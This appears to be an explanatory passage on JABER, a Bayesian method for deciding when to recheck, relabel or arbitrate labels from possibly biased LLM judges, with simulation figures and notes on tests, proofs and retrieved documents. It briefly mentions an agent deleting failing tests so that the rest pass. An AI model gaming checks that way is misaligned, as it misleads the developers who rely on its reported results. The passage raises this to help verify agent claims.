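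JABER applies Bayes' rule to all four rows of the table. After each inspection, it multiplies each row's probability by the chance of the observed result, then rescales the four probabilities to add up to one. A right label with the bias active would have passed about 19 times, and a wrong label without the bias about 5 times, so both become very unlikely. The other two rows keep their original ratio of 0.30 to 0.20, so the estimated chance that the label is right stays at about 60%.

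A new label is more informative because the bias affects it less. If it agrees with the current label, the chance that the current label is right rises to 74%. If it differs, the new label has a 63% chance of being right. Relabelling therefore raises the overall chance of a correct label from 60% to 70%. In the paper's example, a new label costs 3 units. If an error costs 20 units, the improvement is worth only 2, so relabelling isn't worthwhile. If an error costs 80, the improvement is worth 8, so it is. A relabeller that was just as susceptible to the bias would add nothing.

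JABER chooses an action by working backwards from the last check the budget allows and calculating the expected total cost of each option. In simulations, this cost was 4.65% lower on average than for a version that estimated correctness and bias separately, without tracking which combinations were likely. It was 10.05% lower than for a version that planned only one check ahead. Both figures assume a high cost for errors. With a lower error cost, planning further ahead reduced the total cost by 3.40%.

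These simulations gave the planner the judges' true reliability and susceptibility to bias, which a developer would have to estimate. A poor estimate can lead to bad decisions. In one test on health questions, Yang and colleagues estimated that new labels would be right 72.7% of the time, so JABER left every question unresolved. The new labels were right 80% of the time, and always relabelling would have cost less when new labels were cheap.

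In a test with real models on 40 factual claims, JABER made no errors, but neither did several simpler methods. JABER cost 2.67% less than the version with separate estimates and the same as a fixed sequence of checks.

Before adding another reviewer, a developer can use gold items to check whether it supports right labels more often than wrong ones. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, Yang and colleagues found that later judgments supported 68.8% of the right initial choices and 68.5% of the wrong ones, so paying for more of those judgments would have been a waste.

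### Tests, proofs and documents

Tools can provide evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. For the transcripts, the developer could check the agent's claim by rerunning the tests. These should be the original tests, because an agent that deleted the failing ones would pass the rest.

A label based on running code can still be wrong, because the test may not check exactly what the label claims. The benchmark that Ding and Wu studied counts a bug as reproduced if an input crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one. Of one model's 1,286 inputs that passed this test, 89 were classified under their procedure as triggering a different bug and 10 as lacking enough evidence. In one case, the input had triggered an unrelated bug that the repaired version also fixed. A language model did much of this review, so the counts need an independent check.

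A proof checker such as Lean can verify that every step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones. It can't verify that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, so someone still has to check the translation.

Retrieved documents can correct a mistake that several models share. One claim used to test JABER was that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The claim is false, but the models received background text that gave the date as 22 September, and both the inspector and the relabeller accepted the claim. JABER estimated a 76% chance that they were right but still sent the claim to arbitration, where another model looked up the evidence and rejected it.

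The accuracy of the new labels depends on which documents the model receives. In the tests on health questions, new labels were right 92.5% of the time when the researchers used the known answer to choose a helpful passage. When the model received two conflicting passages, accuracy fell to 80%. People running a real pipeline don't have the answer in advance, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.
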